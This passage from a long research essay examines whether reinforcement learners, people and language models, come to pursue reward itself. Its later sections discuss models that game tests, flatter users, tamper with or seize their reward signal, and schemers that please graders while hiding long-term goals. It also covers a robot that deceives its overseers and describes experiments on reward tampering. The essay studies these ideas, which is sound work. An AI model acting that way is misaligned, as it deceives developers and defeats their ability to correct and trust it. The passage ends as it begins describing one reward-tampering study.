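Two other findings fit less well. The rats without dopamine could still learn to dislike a sweet taste after it had been paired with illness, and they gaped when they tasted it again. So at least one kind of learned preference doesn't need dopamine, and an account based on a single reinforcing signal leaves it out. Robinson and Berridge also describe wanting as something that stress, hunger or withdrawal can immediately intensify. If so, dopamine affects what an animal does now as well as what it learns for later. Some of a rat's lever-pressing may then come from a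 desire caused by the last stimulation rather than from the accumulated effect of past rewards.

Addiction also challenges the argument that a learner will protect what it cares about. Many people with an addiction sincerely want to quit and can describe exactly what the drug is doing to them. But Robinson and Berridge report that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of patients who get opioids for pain develop problems with them. Many people who misuse drugs when they are young stop by their thirties or forties. Direct access to the reward signal leads to addiction in only some people, and knowing the danger in advance seems to help mostly those who act on that knowledge before they start.

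### Choosing between reality and a good experience

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted for the rest of your life. While connected, you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would actually be floating in a tank. He thought most people would refuse, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. Pope and Turner make much the same point with their example of the mother who would rather her child were safe.

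Surveys have confirmed that most people refuse. In Dan Weijers's *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), 84% of the students he asked said they would not connect to the machine. But some may have feared that it would break down, or just preferred the life they already had.

Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility by reversing the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had taken place inside such a machine, and that they could now leave or stay. If people mainly cared about reality, most should leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay. The share was 50% when he told them that they were really a rich artist in Monaco, and 87% when he told them that they were really in a high-security prison.

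De Brigard took this as evidence that people prefer whatever they are used to. Weijers tried to remove that preference by asking students about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and now had to choose between the two lives. Slightly more than half of the students thought the machine would be better for him.

These results weaken the experience machine as evidence that people care about reality as such. They are less damaging to Pope and Turner's claim that people come to value particular things they have spent years thinking about. Someone who learns that her life is a simulation has still spent it with her sister and friends, and she would lose them by leaving. Staying could therefore express the same attachments that make other people refuse to connect. But if the account can explain both answers so easily, neither answer tests it well. The question about the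 stranger is more informative because the students had no attachments of their own at stake. When they answered it, the preference for reality largely disappeared.

Turner concedes that most people would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza. This seems right, and it suggests that whether people would accept the pleasure alone depends on what they would give up. Few people care about a slice of pizza for its own sake, while many care about a child that way. The survey questions are about whole lives, so they don't show how people choose in cases between these, such as a hobby or the respect of colleagues.

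Questions about the experience machine also concern pleasure, which Robinson and Berridge's work gives us reason to distinguish from the dopamine signal. A student who says she would happily enter the machine is saying that she wants a life full of good experiences, not that she wants bursts of dopamine. She would probably turn down bursts that she couldn't feel.

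## Other explanations of why people care about the world

Most people care about more than a signal in their brains, but Pope and Turner's explanation of how this happens may not be the right one. Steven Byrnes thinks much depends on what the brain rewards. Other researchers think people use reward as information about what matters to them. Even if Pope and Turner are right about people, evolution may have made people so unusual that we can learn little from them about other reinforcement learners.

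### Rewards for sympathy and approval

Byrnes agrees with Pope and Turner that the brain learns by reinforcement from innate rewards, and that many of the resulting desires are about things in the world. But in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he finds existing explanations of why people don't usually treat one another as tools, including shard theory, "wrong, handwavy, or otherwise unsatisfying". He thinks a learner that simply pursued what it had come to want would be ruthless by default.

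His own explanation is that people have innate social rewards. He attributes them to a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a brain region that also regulates hunger and body temperature, but these cell groups are still hypothetical.

Sympathy reward makes another person's happiness feel good and their distress feel bad. A girl who sees her brother fall off his bicycle feels bad, and feels better when he stops crying. Reward strengthens whatever she did to comfort him, and she comes to want him to be well. It could also strengthen looking away, since that also ends the unpleasant feeling. This may be why Byrnes connects sympathy reward with dehumanization as well as compassion.

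Approval reward depends on how another person responds to us, and is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Byrnes imagines talking to a woman called Zoe. He feels good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems unhappy, so he comes to want her to like him and what he is doing. The reward then generalizes to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think. He guesses that most people get such signals thousands of times a day.

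Unlike juice, which triggers reward through taste, imagined approval triggers it through a thought. Suppose a boy finds a wallet when nobody is around. When he thinks of keeping it, he imagines what his grandfather would say, and he feels bad before he has done anything. When he thinks of returning it, he feels good. Reward still strengthens the thoughts that came before it, as in Pope and Turner's account, but here a thought also causes the reward.

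Byrnes uses this to explain why people want to be the kind of person who cares. He argues that for most agents, the main effect of wanting something is getting it, so an agent that wants diamonds also has a reason to keep wanting them. People are different, since they often want candy but wish they didn't, or dislike homework but wish they liked it. He thinks a person's reward function responds directly to her desires. If she imagines that people she admires would be impressed by her wanting to study, wanting to study feels good. The desires she regards as truly her own are roughly those that would impress her friends and idols.

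Byrnes contrasts approval reward with a reward button that someone secretly presses whenever they notice their robot following the rules. He expects this robot to end up wanting to be noticed following the rules, and to be willing to deceive people. The person can respond only to what they see, so the button never discourages a plan to cheat in private. He therefore expects AI systems built around reinforcement learning to lack approval reward unless programmers deliberately put it into the reward function, which he says nobody yet knows how to do.

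### How well social rewards explain human values

Long-term plans fit Byrnes's view well. Suppose an 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years signs up for a chemistry class. If she discounted future reward by 1% a day, the reward of being a doctor would count for only about 10⁻²⁴ of its value. She has also never been a doctor, so no past reward for being one could have strengthened her plan. Byrnes thinks the motivation in such cases is almost always an immediate feeling of pride, which she may get from telling her friends about the plan or just imagining it. Pope and Turner could reply that reward has strengthened smaller steps, such as studying for tests, and that she knows these lead to medical school. This explains why she takes chemistry better than why she chose medicine.

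Both accounts can also explain why the mother would choose her child's safety over a comforting false belief. Pope and Turner's explanation relies on her years of caring for the child. In the approval reward explanation, choosing the comforting lie would mean seeing herself as a mother who let her child die, and that thought feels terrible when she has to choose. Her choice would then be partly about herself, which few parents would say of their own choices, but they might not know all their motives.

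The accounts differ more on whether people protect their values. Turner's trash robot declines to press its reward button because pressing it would change what it cares about. Byrnes agrees that a planning agent without approval reward would try to keep its current desires. But he points out that people often welcome changes in their values and see them as growth. He attributes this to approval reward too, since people who admire open-mindedness will want to be open-minded. On this view, someone might refuse heroin because she doesn't want to be an addict, and not only because addiction would threaten the other things she cares about.

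People who lack these social rewards might provide evidence. When asked about sociopaths, Byrnes agreed that they have very weak approval and sympathy rewards, and said that a separate drive mainly explains why they seek dominance. But Pope and Turner would also expect different innate rewards to produce different values. They and Byrnes disagree mostly about how much the reward function contains.

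Turner's argument about the genome raises a problem for Byrnes. Genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent Zoe or the boy's grandfather, so it isn't obvious how an inborn circuit could respond to thoughts about them. One possible solution is that the circuit first responds to what the senses detect in face-to-face meetings, and this response then generalizes to thoughts about the same people. But Byrnes says the details of how approval reward works in people are not settled.

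If the reward comes from imagined approval, people may also be able to manipulate it by changing whose approval they imagine. One of Byrnes's readers reported doing this with a fictional character. The reader had been "pathologically selfless", but began to feel proud of selfish acts and hardly reacted when loved ones died. This is only one person's account, and the change could have had other causes.

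### Evolution's choice of reward

If Byrnes is right, people care about one another because evolution gave them an unusual set of rewards. This matters for an argument Turner made in a discussion on Richard Ngo's short-form page. Turner said that people learn by reinforcement and care about many things besides reward. This is more likely if reinforcement learners usually come to care about the world than if they usually come to want reward, so the human case is evidence that they usually come to care about the world.

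Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that this is "incredibly weak evidence". Over millions of generations, evolution selected animals that were good at pursuing things outside themselves, so we would expect animals to have such goals whether or not reinforcement learners usually develop them. Suppose 99 out of 100 reward designs produce creatures that pursue the reward signal and neglect their young. Those creatures would leave few descendants, so the survivors would mostly have the remaining design, and would learn by reinforcement and care about the world, as people do. But an engineer who picked a design at random would probably get one of the other 99.

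To see how much this matters, we can use Bayes' rule. Suppose we start with even odds on whether reinforcement learners usually want reward or usually want other things. We then multiply the odds by the ratio between the chances of getting people like us in the two cases. If reinforcement learners usually want other things, let that chance be 0.8. The conclusion then depends on how likely evolution was to produce people like us if reinforcement learners usually want reward:

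| Chance of people like us if learners usually want reward | Chance if they usually want other things | Resulting probability that they usually want other things |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 57% |

If there is a 0.1 chance that people would care about the world even if Turner's view were wrong, people are strong evidence for his view. Someone who started with even odds would then give it a probability of 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If the chance is 0.6, people provide little evidence for it. Christiano said that the human case changed his odds by less than 10%, which would move someone from even odds to at most about 52%.

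Turner later estimated the chance in the first column at about 0.2. He questioned whether evolution had favoured caring about the world. He imagined an ancestor who wanted only the good feelings that come from eating bread, having sex or watching the birth of his son. If the best way to get these feelings was to do the things themselves, it isn't clear why he would have had fewer descendants than someone who cared about the things themselves. He might have looked for shortcuts to the feelings, but masturbation is such a shortcut, and evolution hasn't stopped people from enjoying it. Turner also thought that if reinforcement usually produces brains that don't care about the world, evolution might have had no easy way to produce brains that do.

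Another participant asked whether this ancestor would sacrifice himself for his children when doing so would help his genes survive. Turner thought the ancestor probably wouldn't, and said this might count against his own point by one bit, or a factor of two. Doubling Turner's estimate from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the resulting probability from 80% to 67%.

As the question about sacrifice suggests, caring about the world seems to have a real advantage. Someone who wants only to feel that his children are safe will do less for them whenever there is an easier way to get the feeling. There was therefore some selection pressure in favour of parents like the mother in Pope and Turner's example, although we don't know how strong it was or how easily brains could respond to it.

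Christiano also doubts that people are mainly reinforcement learners. He says it is easy to build a brain that uses reinforcement as one part of a more complicated system and ends up with many other goals. He thinks people care about reward more than he would have guessed, given how little reinforcement learning a person can do in a lifetime. If other systems supply much of what people care about, people's concern for the world is even weaker evidence about what reinforcement does by itself.

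Ngo and Christiano had a related disagreement about what learners can come to care about. Ngo thinks reward is a hard goal to learn because the learner doesn't observe it directly, just as it is easier for people to care about their children than about their genes. Christiano replied that people had no concept of genes while they evolved, whereas a trained model will understand reward. He suggested comparing the wish for children with the wish to leave a legacy, which people also have even though they won't be alive to observe it.

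Even if these objections are correct, the human case still proves that a mind that learns partly by reinforcement can care about the world, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens.

### Reward as evidence about what matters

John Wentworth and David Lorell propose a different role for reward. They argue that people don't fully know their own values and use reward as evidence about them, much as they use what they see as evidence about the world. On this view, someone who enjoys her first painting class has learned something about what she values.

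Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that painting matters to her. If it does, she has an 80% chance of enjoying the class, and if it doesn't, a 30% chance. After she enjoys it, the probability that painting matters to her rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.15), or about 73%. If she then learns that someone put a drug in her tea that makes nearly everyone feel wonderful, the probability goes back to about 50%, because she would probably have enjoyed the class whether or not painting matters to her.

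If reward only strengthens earlier thoughts, the discovery has no such effect. The good feeling has already made her more likely to sign up again, and learning its cause doesn't reverse the change. She could still decide against painting for other reasons, but her attraction to it would fade only through further experience. Treating reward as evidence also requires a mind that can ask where the reward came from, whereas reward can strengthen a thought without the learner interpreting it.

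In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) develops a similar view in response to what he calls the puzzle of reward. Reward in the brain is supposed to be both a simple, innate signal that drives learning and what an agent ultimately aims at. He argues that nothing in people can be both.

If reward is an innate signal from things like food, sex and injury, people would pursue science or love only as a means to more of those signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. But we treat compulsive phone scrolling, for example, as a problem, and people can resist it when they think about it. If reward is instead the satisfaction of learned goals, such as having children who do well, we need to explain how people learned those goals. Learning seems to require something to aim at, and the goals were supposed to provide that.

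De Font-Reaulx solves this by separating the two roles. The innate signal is evidence about what he calls basic value, a quantity that the mind represents and tries to increase but can't observe directly. He compares this to judging distance by sight. Light on the retina changes our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the light.

His version can use the ordinary learning rule, in which a prediction error corrects a value estimate. The signal replaces reward in the calculation, but the estimate is now a forecast of basic value. Under simple conditions, the estimates become correct if the signal matches basic value on average in every situation. If the signal is consistently wrong, however, more experience won't correct them. For example, someone whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar will keep overestimating the value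 of cake however much she eats.

Reasoning can correct such errors. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. This helps explain why the new vegetarian's feelings about dozens of dishes changed at once. It could also explain why people refuse to stimulate their own reward signals. Once we know that someone has manufactured a signal, we can discount it, as we do with an optical illusion.

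### When evidence leads to the button

De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead, because doing so would mean deliberately creating misleading evidence about its own goal. However, Cohen and colleagues conclude that an idealized agent that also treats reward as evidence has reason to take over the channel that delivers its reward.

Cohen and colleagues disagree with de Font-Reaulx because they allow for different possible goals. Cohen and colleagues' agent takes seriously the possibility that its goal is for the reward to be sent, while de Font-Reaulx assumes that the reward signal is only evidence of something else. His assumption may be true of people, but the theory would have to explain why their minds never seriously consider that the signal itself is what matters.

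It's also unclear what a misleading signal would mislead someone about. De Font-Reaulx says basic value is defined by its role in the mind and needn't correspond to anything in the world. In his example, Kurt tries to increase holiness, and we can explain his behaviour even if holiness doesn't exist. But if nothing makes Kurt's estimates of holiness correct, it is hard to say why a drug that made everything seem holy would mislead him. Calling drug rewards misleading requires some standard for what a person really values, and innate signals alone don't seem to provide one.

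Addiction is also a problem for the evidence view. Many people know that a drug caused their pleasure and want it anyway. De Font-Reaulx could say that a craving is a kind of illusion, since optical illusions also persist after we know about them. But people who know that a stick only looks bent in water don't usually act as if it were bent, whereas people with an addiction often act on their cravings. The cocaine users who pressed the drug button without feeling anything are even harder to explain this way, because they had no experience from which to conclude that the drug mattered to them.

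The two processes could easily coexist. A person may reinterpret some rewards when she has time to think, while reward keeps strengthening her habits regardless of what she concludes.

### Values in how a mind divides up its options

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that looking only at reward misses part of what people value. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and later became an atheist. She no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still thinks of days as ending at sunset. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because some of her old values remain in the way she divides up her options.

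In reinforcement learning, this division is called a state space. A learner can't estimate a separate value for every detail of the world, so it groups situations and actions into categories. The maze robot's designers chose its squares and four moves, but people have to choose their own categories. For example, a person can treat tomorrow as a choice between working and resting, or between staying in and going out.

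These categories limit what a person can learn from reward. Aronowitz imagines Hamza, who cares about birds and is buying windows. He compares single and double glazing, although a visible coating makes much more difference to birds. Suppose 90% of coated windows and 40% of clear ones are safe for birds. Suppose also that half of double-glazed windows are coated, but only 40% of single-glazed ones are. Then 65% of double-glazed windows are safe, compared with 60% of single-glazed ones. If reward for safe windows only strengthens "choose double glazing", Hamza will choose a safe window at most 65% of the time, whereas choosing coated windows would raise that to 90%.

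One might object that Hamza's values are fine and he has just described his choice badly. Aronowitz replies that the categories people use don't simply follow from what they currently find rewarding. Experiments on how people divide a film into events support this. In one, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, probably because French tends to use a new verb for each part of such a movement. Language, culture and a person's past all affect these divisions, and revising them every time a person's values changed would take a lot of effort.

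Aronowitz says that the categories are therefore part of what people value. If Hamza keeps overlooking what matters to birds, he only partly cares about them. She also describes Zaid, who has no interest in birds but picks up his brother's habit of noticing which choices affect them. She thinks this habit gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, whereas on a view based only on reward, the habit would be a mistake.

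This seems plausible for someone who never notices what a friend needs, since paying attention to people is part of caring about them. It is less convincing for Masha, whose question about lunch might be a leftover habit. Aronowitz knows of no experiments on whether old values survive in people's categories. Her claim fits well with shard theory, because a shard is active only in certain kinds of situation, and the learner's categories help determine which situations count as similar.

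### Observations that would separate the accounts

An experiment like the drugged painting class could test whether people treat reward as evidence. Researchers could give two groups the same pleasant experience with an unfamiliar activity, then truthfully tell one group that a drug had caused the pleasure. If reward works mainly as evidence, that group should lose interest at once. If it mainly strengthens earlier thoughts, both groups should keep choosing the activity until they have done it several times without the drug. The researchers would have to observe people's choices as well as ask for their opinions, since the cocaine users' opinions about the buttons did not match their choices.

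Byrnes's account depends on a circuit that researchers could look for. If its cell groups exist, suppressing them in social animals should weaken the animals' concern for companions without affecting how they learn about food. In people, the dopamine signal should respond when someone who is alone imagines approval from a person they admire. If it responds only to actual approval, imagined approval can't be the innate reward Byrnes describes, though people could still have learned to care about it.

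More evidence about people can do little to answer Christiano's objection, because evolution selected everyone's reward function. Researchers would have to train many artificial learners in the same rich environment with many different reward functions, without first selecting the functions that produced good behaviour. They could then count how many learners preferred the reward signal to the things that normally caused it. If only a few reward functions produced learners that cared about those things, the human case would show what a well-chosen reward function can achieve, but not what reinforcement usually does.

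Researchers could test Aronowitz's claim by giving former believers like Masha two menus with the same dishes, one sorted by meat and dairy and the other by spiciness. If their old values survive only in the question they ask themselves, they should combine meat and dairy more often when using the menu sorted by spiciness, because it prompts a different question. If they avoid the combination with both menus, they probably still dislike it, and the reward-based accounts could explain that without treating their categories as values.

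## Why language models may learn to pursue reward

A child comes to care about juice, parents and friends years before learning that brains have a reward system. By the time a language model receives its first reward, however, it has already learned to predict a great deal of text about reinforcement learning, including arguments about whether AI systems will want reward.

Turner argued in 2022 that if reward strengthens the thoughts that lead to it, reward probably can't become a learner's main aim unless the learner thinks about reward before other aims have formed. He assumed that a learner at that stage, like a child, knows nothing about reward and so has no thoughts about it to strengthen. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he withdraws this argument for language models, though he still thinks it applies to people.

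He says he made the mistake because he was used to thinking about robots that learn from scratch, like the one with the trash and the button, and didn't yet understand language models well. He did warn in his original essay that pretraining would change an agent's initial computations in a way he had not tried to analyse.

### What pretraining supplies

A pretrained network probably has features for graders, tests and scores, because they help it predict text about those subjects. If a programming task activates these features and the answer earns reward, the update can strengthen their influence on what the model does next, just as the grabbing robot's update strengthened the influence of what it saw. The model can also write about graders, tests or scores in its reasoning, and if the answer earns reward, REINFORCE makes that reasoning more likely along with the answer.

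Pretraining also weakens Turner's comparison between thoughts about reward and thoughts about blue walls, because a language model's training text often connects AI systems with reward, and there is no similar reason to expect it to connect them with blue walls.

None of this shows that thoughts about reward will come to dominate, since a pretrained model can also think about what the user needs or how the program works. How often the model thinks about its grader matters, not just whether it can. In the earlier example of a trash robot whose trainer makes mistakes, the thought about reward took over about a hundred times sooner when it was ten times as common at the start.

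### Turner's revised forecast

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, and gives three reasons:

- Pretrained models learn the stereotype that smart AIs are always trying to get reward. A model that comes to regard itself as a smart AI may then act out the stereotype. He calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.
- It seems much easier to give a language model a chosen aim than he had expected, and that aim could be reward. A developer could simply tell the model to prioritise it. He also suggests a way to train the priority in, which is to tell a model to complete tasks in order to maximise a numerical reward and then train it on the results, perhaps without the instruction.
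- Models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement begins. By his own 2022 reasoning, reward can therefore strengthen shards that seek it.

The stereotype and the concept both come from pretraining, but a model might act out the stereotype before it has received any reward, whereas the concept has an effect only once reinforcement builds on it. The ease of choosing a model's aim matters mainly if someone chooses badly. However, Azarbal's experiment with honest code used the same swap of prompts that Turner suggests and made a model game tests more often, so a developer might cause similar behavior by accident.

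Turner still predicts that no one will train a system with reinforcement learning and find that it has spontaneously become a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show a system that makes the choice a reward optimizer would make more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and that tries to influence the reward signal. The behaviour would also have to come from standard training, so a model told to maximise reward, or trained on examples of doing so, would not count.

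His second prediction is about the cause. Even if such a system appeared, it might only be imitating what it had read about AI. The prediction fails only if researchers also rule this out, for instance by finding the same behaviour in a model whose training text never mentioned AI. Separating imitation from reinforcement makes sense for someone studying what reinforcement does by itself, but it matters less to a developer, who has to deal with a model that takes over its reward signal whatever the cause.

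Turner supports the forecast mainly by noting that models have so far almost never tampered with their reward, even when experimenters tried to lead them to do so. His revised reasons suggest that this might change. The standard for proving him wrong is also so high that a model could think about its grader on most tasks, and do whatever it thought the grader liked, without meeting it.

His readers disagree about how naturally a model would go on to tamper with its reward. One thinks it quite plausible that AIs will care about literal reward, and points out that many people would probably try wireheading if it worked reliably. This reader thinks most people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward. Another doubts that a model in a well-built training system would ever stumble on a way to overwrite its reward. If it never did, training would have no such act to strengthen.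 Pretraining only partly answers this doubt, because it can give a model the idea of tampering without any exploration, but the model would still need an opportunity to try it and earn reward for doing so.

### Selection along a chain of consequences

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more general way to predict what models will want in December 2025. Their behavioural selection model starts from the idea that a pattern of thought spreads through a network if it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected. To find out which patterns will do this, they draw a graph of what an action can cause. For a model that writes code, a simplified version looks like this:

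pattern of thought → code → tests pass → reward → pattern gains strength → pattern influences the deployed model → long-term effects

A pattern could aim at almost any point on this chain, but patterns differ in how much influence in deployment they gain through the actions they cause in training. Mallen's later essay for Redwood Research names three families of patterns that can gain the most influence this way, all to about the same degree.

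Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment or something shortly before it on the chain, and schemers aim at something after it. Mallen calls the remaining family kludges, which are mixtures of narrow habits. Such a model might try to make tests pass, hardcode an answer when a test is wrong, and flatter users when they seem to like it. None of these habits concerns reward, but a mixture that suits the training tasks well enough can earn as much reward as a model that thinks only about reward.

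An ideal member of any of these families would game a test whenever doing so was rewarded in training, so catching a model gaming a test doesn't show which family it belongs to. The families behave differently only when circumstances change.

If the families earn equal reward, whichever is most common at the start becomes even more common, as with the cleaning robot's thoughts. The outcome is therefore determined by the network's starting tendencies, which for a language model come largely from pretraining and the fine-tuning that follows it.

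Geodesic simulated a version of this with a good motive and a bad one that lead to success equally often on the training tasks but to different behavior on other tasks. Three runs started with different mixtures of the two motives. Their success rates were indistinguishable during training, but only the run that started with more of the good motive did well on the other tasks.

The result depends on the motives earning exactly the same reward, and real motives may not. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive could weaken relative to an honest one because a schemer sometimes defects and so produces the rewarded behaviour less reliably. Graders' mistakes have the opposite effect because they favour a model that thinks about what the grader will accept.

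### Simplicity, and the trouble with counting

Mallen argues that reward-seeking may start with an advantage because it is simple. A desire for reward applies to every task, so every task can reinforce it, while a habit of hardcoding can be reinforced only on tasks with tests. Scheming is also a single aim that applies to every task, but it requires the further thought that reward is worth pursuing only while it serves the model's long-term goal. If training never gives the model a reason to stop pursuing reward, the model never uses that condition and might lose it, becoming a fitness-seeker.

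It is less clear that wanting reward makes a network simpler overall. One reader of Mallen's essay pointed out that the argument works only if wanting reward replaces a lot of what the network would otherwise have to learn. The thought "I should do well on this test" is a very small part of what a model needs in order to do well. A model that wants its proof accepted still has to learn to prove things, so a network that wants reward may be nearly as complicated as one that doesn't.

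Others have tried to work out a network's starting tendencies by counting the goals it could have. An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to please its graders, because a low score could lead its developers to change it. If most possible goals are long-term, scheming might seem likely.

*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an essay on LessWrong, disputes this kind of reasoning. The problem is easier to see in a simpler case. If a network is trained to tell cats from dogs on 20 pictures and then shown ten new ones, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the new pictures, and only one is entirely correct. If each were equally likely, the network would do no better than chance. Trained networks usually do much better, because the rules that fit the training examples are not all equally likely to result from training.

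The objection rebuts a common argument that AIs will scheme, but it doesn't show that they won't. One reply in the discussion was that people who worry about scheming don't typically count functions, as this example does. Perhaps they count goals instead, but they would still need a reason to think training is equally likely to produce each one. Counting adds little until we know how strongly a network tends towards each kind of goal, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Arguing against reward-seeking by listing all the other things a model could want has the same problem.

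The tendencies a model starts with may also differ from those that reinforcement favours. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* concludes that reinforcement favours models that want reward on the current episode, and considers these the most likely. Models that want reward beyond the episode might be more common before reinforcement begins, and they could survive if training selects against them only weakly. They could also survive by pleasing the grader to protect their goal, as a schemer would. The essay considers this moderately likely.

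Developers add another round of selection when they decide which models to keep. Mallen thinks a model that wants reward on the episode will probably reveal itself eventually. If developers then train against whatever revealed it, they may end up with a model that wants influence and hides it better. They could stop training against the warning signs, but then they might keep finding misaligned models while their competitors moved ahead. A better remedy would be to help make honest motives lead to as much reward as the others, and Mallen suggests that inoculation prompting may do this.

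Mallen has since said that the behavioural selection model leaves out how an AI's motives change when it reflects on them, which could matter more than anything the model includes. He compares AIs to people, whose motives owe a great deal to culture as well as to evolution. If future AIs have lasting memories and communicate with one another, their motives may keep changing after training ends.

### Training on many kinds of task

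Geodesic's calculations involve a single task, but AI companies train a language model on many. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to ask whether this variety favours thinking about reward. It calls each kind of task an environment, and writes the expected reward in one environment as

expected reward = p·s_R + (1 − p)·s_L

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward before it answers. The reward-seeking skill, s_R, is the average reward when it does, and the task skill, s_L, is the average reward when it doesn't. The skill gap is s_R − s_L. If it is positive, the model gets more reward on average when it reasons about reward.

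All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. The toy model makes each of them the sigmoid of an adjustable parameter, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so a skill close to perfection improves slowly. If training follows the slope of expected reward with equal learning rates, the parameters change at these speeds:

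- for the habit of reasoning about reward, p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L)
- for the task skill, (1 − p)·s_L(1 − s_L)
- for the reward-seeking skill, p·s_R(1 − s_R)

Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, with a task skill of 0.5 and a reward-seeking skill of 0.8. The habit of reasoning about reward initially grows at a speed of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.00297, while the task skill grows at 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2475, about 83 times faster. The model spends the other 99% of its attempts practising the task without thinking about reward, and it soon gets good enough that thinking about reward no longer helps. By the time its task skill reaches 0.8, the probability of reasoning about reward has risen only to about 1.01%. That probability then falls, because the task skill keeps improving and exceeds the reward-seeking skill.

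Training in a single environment can still favor reward-seeking if the skill gap is large and the task skill is slow to learn, or if the model quickly gets better at using its thoughts about reward.

Now suppose the model trains on N environments that are alike in all these numbers, and that the habit of reasoning about reward transfers completely. Each time thinking about the grader pays off in one environment, the model becomes equally more likely to do it in all the others, so the habit's parameter changes N times as fast. Neither skill transfers. Getting better at sorting dates, for instance, doesn't help with proving theorems. Working through the equations gives these results:

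| Environments | Initial speed of task skill compared with habit | Reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 times as fast | Peaks at about 1.01%, then falls |
| 100 | 0.83 times as fast | Peaks at about 6%, then falls |
| 200 | 0.42 times as fast | Passes 50% when task skill is about 0.63, and takes over |

The habit has to become common before the skill gap closes, and the gap shrinks as the model improves at its tasks. With 100 environments, the habit at first changes faster than the task skill but doesn't become common in time. With these numbers, it would need about 120 environments.

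*Physics of RL* calls this threshold the critical diversity. The threshold is higher when the model starts out reasoning about reward less often. If it does so once in a thousand attempts, the threshold rises to roughly 1,200 environments. In the cases the essay examines, a plot of the threshold against the starting probability is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A low starting probability therefore protects a model only until training includes enough different environments, and developers of general assistants have good reasons to keep adding more.

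The essay also simulates environments with different starting points and learning rates, and similar environments share more of what the model learns. With up to 10,000 environments, the threshold still rises in much the same way when the habit is rarer. We can't infer from these simulations how many environments a real company could safely use, because the essay rescales the distances between environments to make the results comparable.

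The outcome depends heavily on how well the habit and the task skill transfer between environments. If only a tenth of each change in the habit carries over to another environment, the threshold of 120 rises to nearly 1,200. If the task skill transfers as well as the habit does, variety gives the habit no advantage. The skill gap matters just as much. If thinking about the grader lowers the model's reward, training on more environments eliminates the habit faster. If a developer's graders have no weaknesses for a model to guess at, variety would be less risky than this example suggests.

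### What the toy model leaves out

*Physics of RL* describes several of its own assumptions as strong and unrealistic:

- Every answer either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and a single number describes how often it does in each environment.
- Practice at the task doesn't help the model when it reasons about reward.
- The effects of transfer between environments simply add up.
- Training covers all environments at once and continues until there is nothing left to learn. The essay reports that harder tasks introduced over time seem to give similar results.

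The assumption about practice is probably the least realistic, because a model that thinks about what the grader will accept usually still has to do most of the task. The essay suggests a better version, in which getting better at the task also raises the reward a model earns when it thinks about reward. Reward-seeking would then be more likely to win, since task skill could no longer close the gap in reward so easily.

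One reader wanted the toy model to account for the resources each way of thinking uses. If a model needs a separate skill for each environment, and thinking about reward works as well as those skills in all of them, training might favour thinking about reward because it uses fewer resources. But if thinking about reward is useless without the skill for a given environment, the model has to learn that skill anyway, and the reasoning about reward is wasted. These opposite conclusions correspond to the two sides of the dispute over whether wanting reward simplifies a network.

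The same reader pointed out that other general abilities, such as arithmetic, also help in many environments, so broad usefulness doesn't set reward-seeking apart. Varied training should strengthen arithmetic, careful reading and checking one's work in the same way it would strengthen reward-seeking. These abilities also help a model earn more reward without thinking about its grader, which leaves less for reward-seeking to add. Another reader thought narrower motives might make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. For example, a model motivated to find bugs might find more of them than one focused on what would score well.

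The toy model also gives little indication of how dangerous the result would be. It counts a model as reasoning about reward whether the model pursues reward as an end or as a means, so schemers and fitness-seekers both contribute to p. A model that works out what a good grader would reward, and then does that, also counts. In the discussion, a reader gave the example of an AI rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. The AI could seize control of its own reward signal, force the user to exercise forever, or suggest a sensible exercise routine. The essay's author replied that a reward-seeker might well suggest the sensible routine.

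The essay proposes testing the toy model with experiments in which researchers set its quantities. They would fine-tune a language model to reason about reward at a known rate, choose tasks on which this reasoning helps by a known amount, and measure how far the habit and the skills transfer to tasks outside the training set. They could then train copies on increasing numbers of environments. If the toy model is roughly right, copies that start out reasoning about reward more often should need fewer environments before the habit becomes dominant.

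## Experiments on whether trained models pursue reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model rewarded for mild gaming would go on to more serious kinds, including tampering with its own reward. They gave a model a series of five tasks that it could game. It could game the mildest only by flattering users, while the last gave it access to the code that computed its reward.

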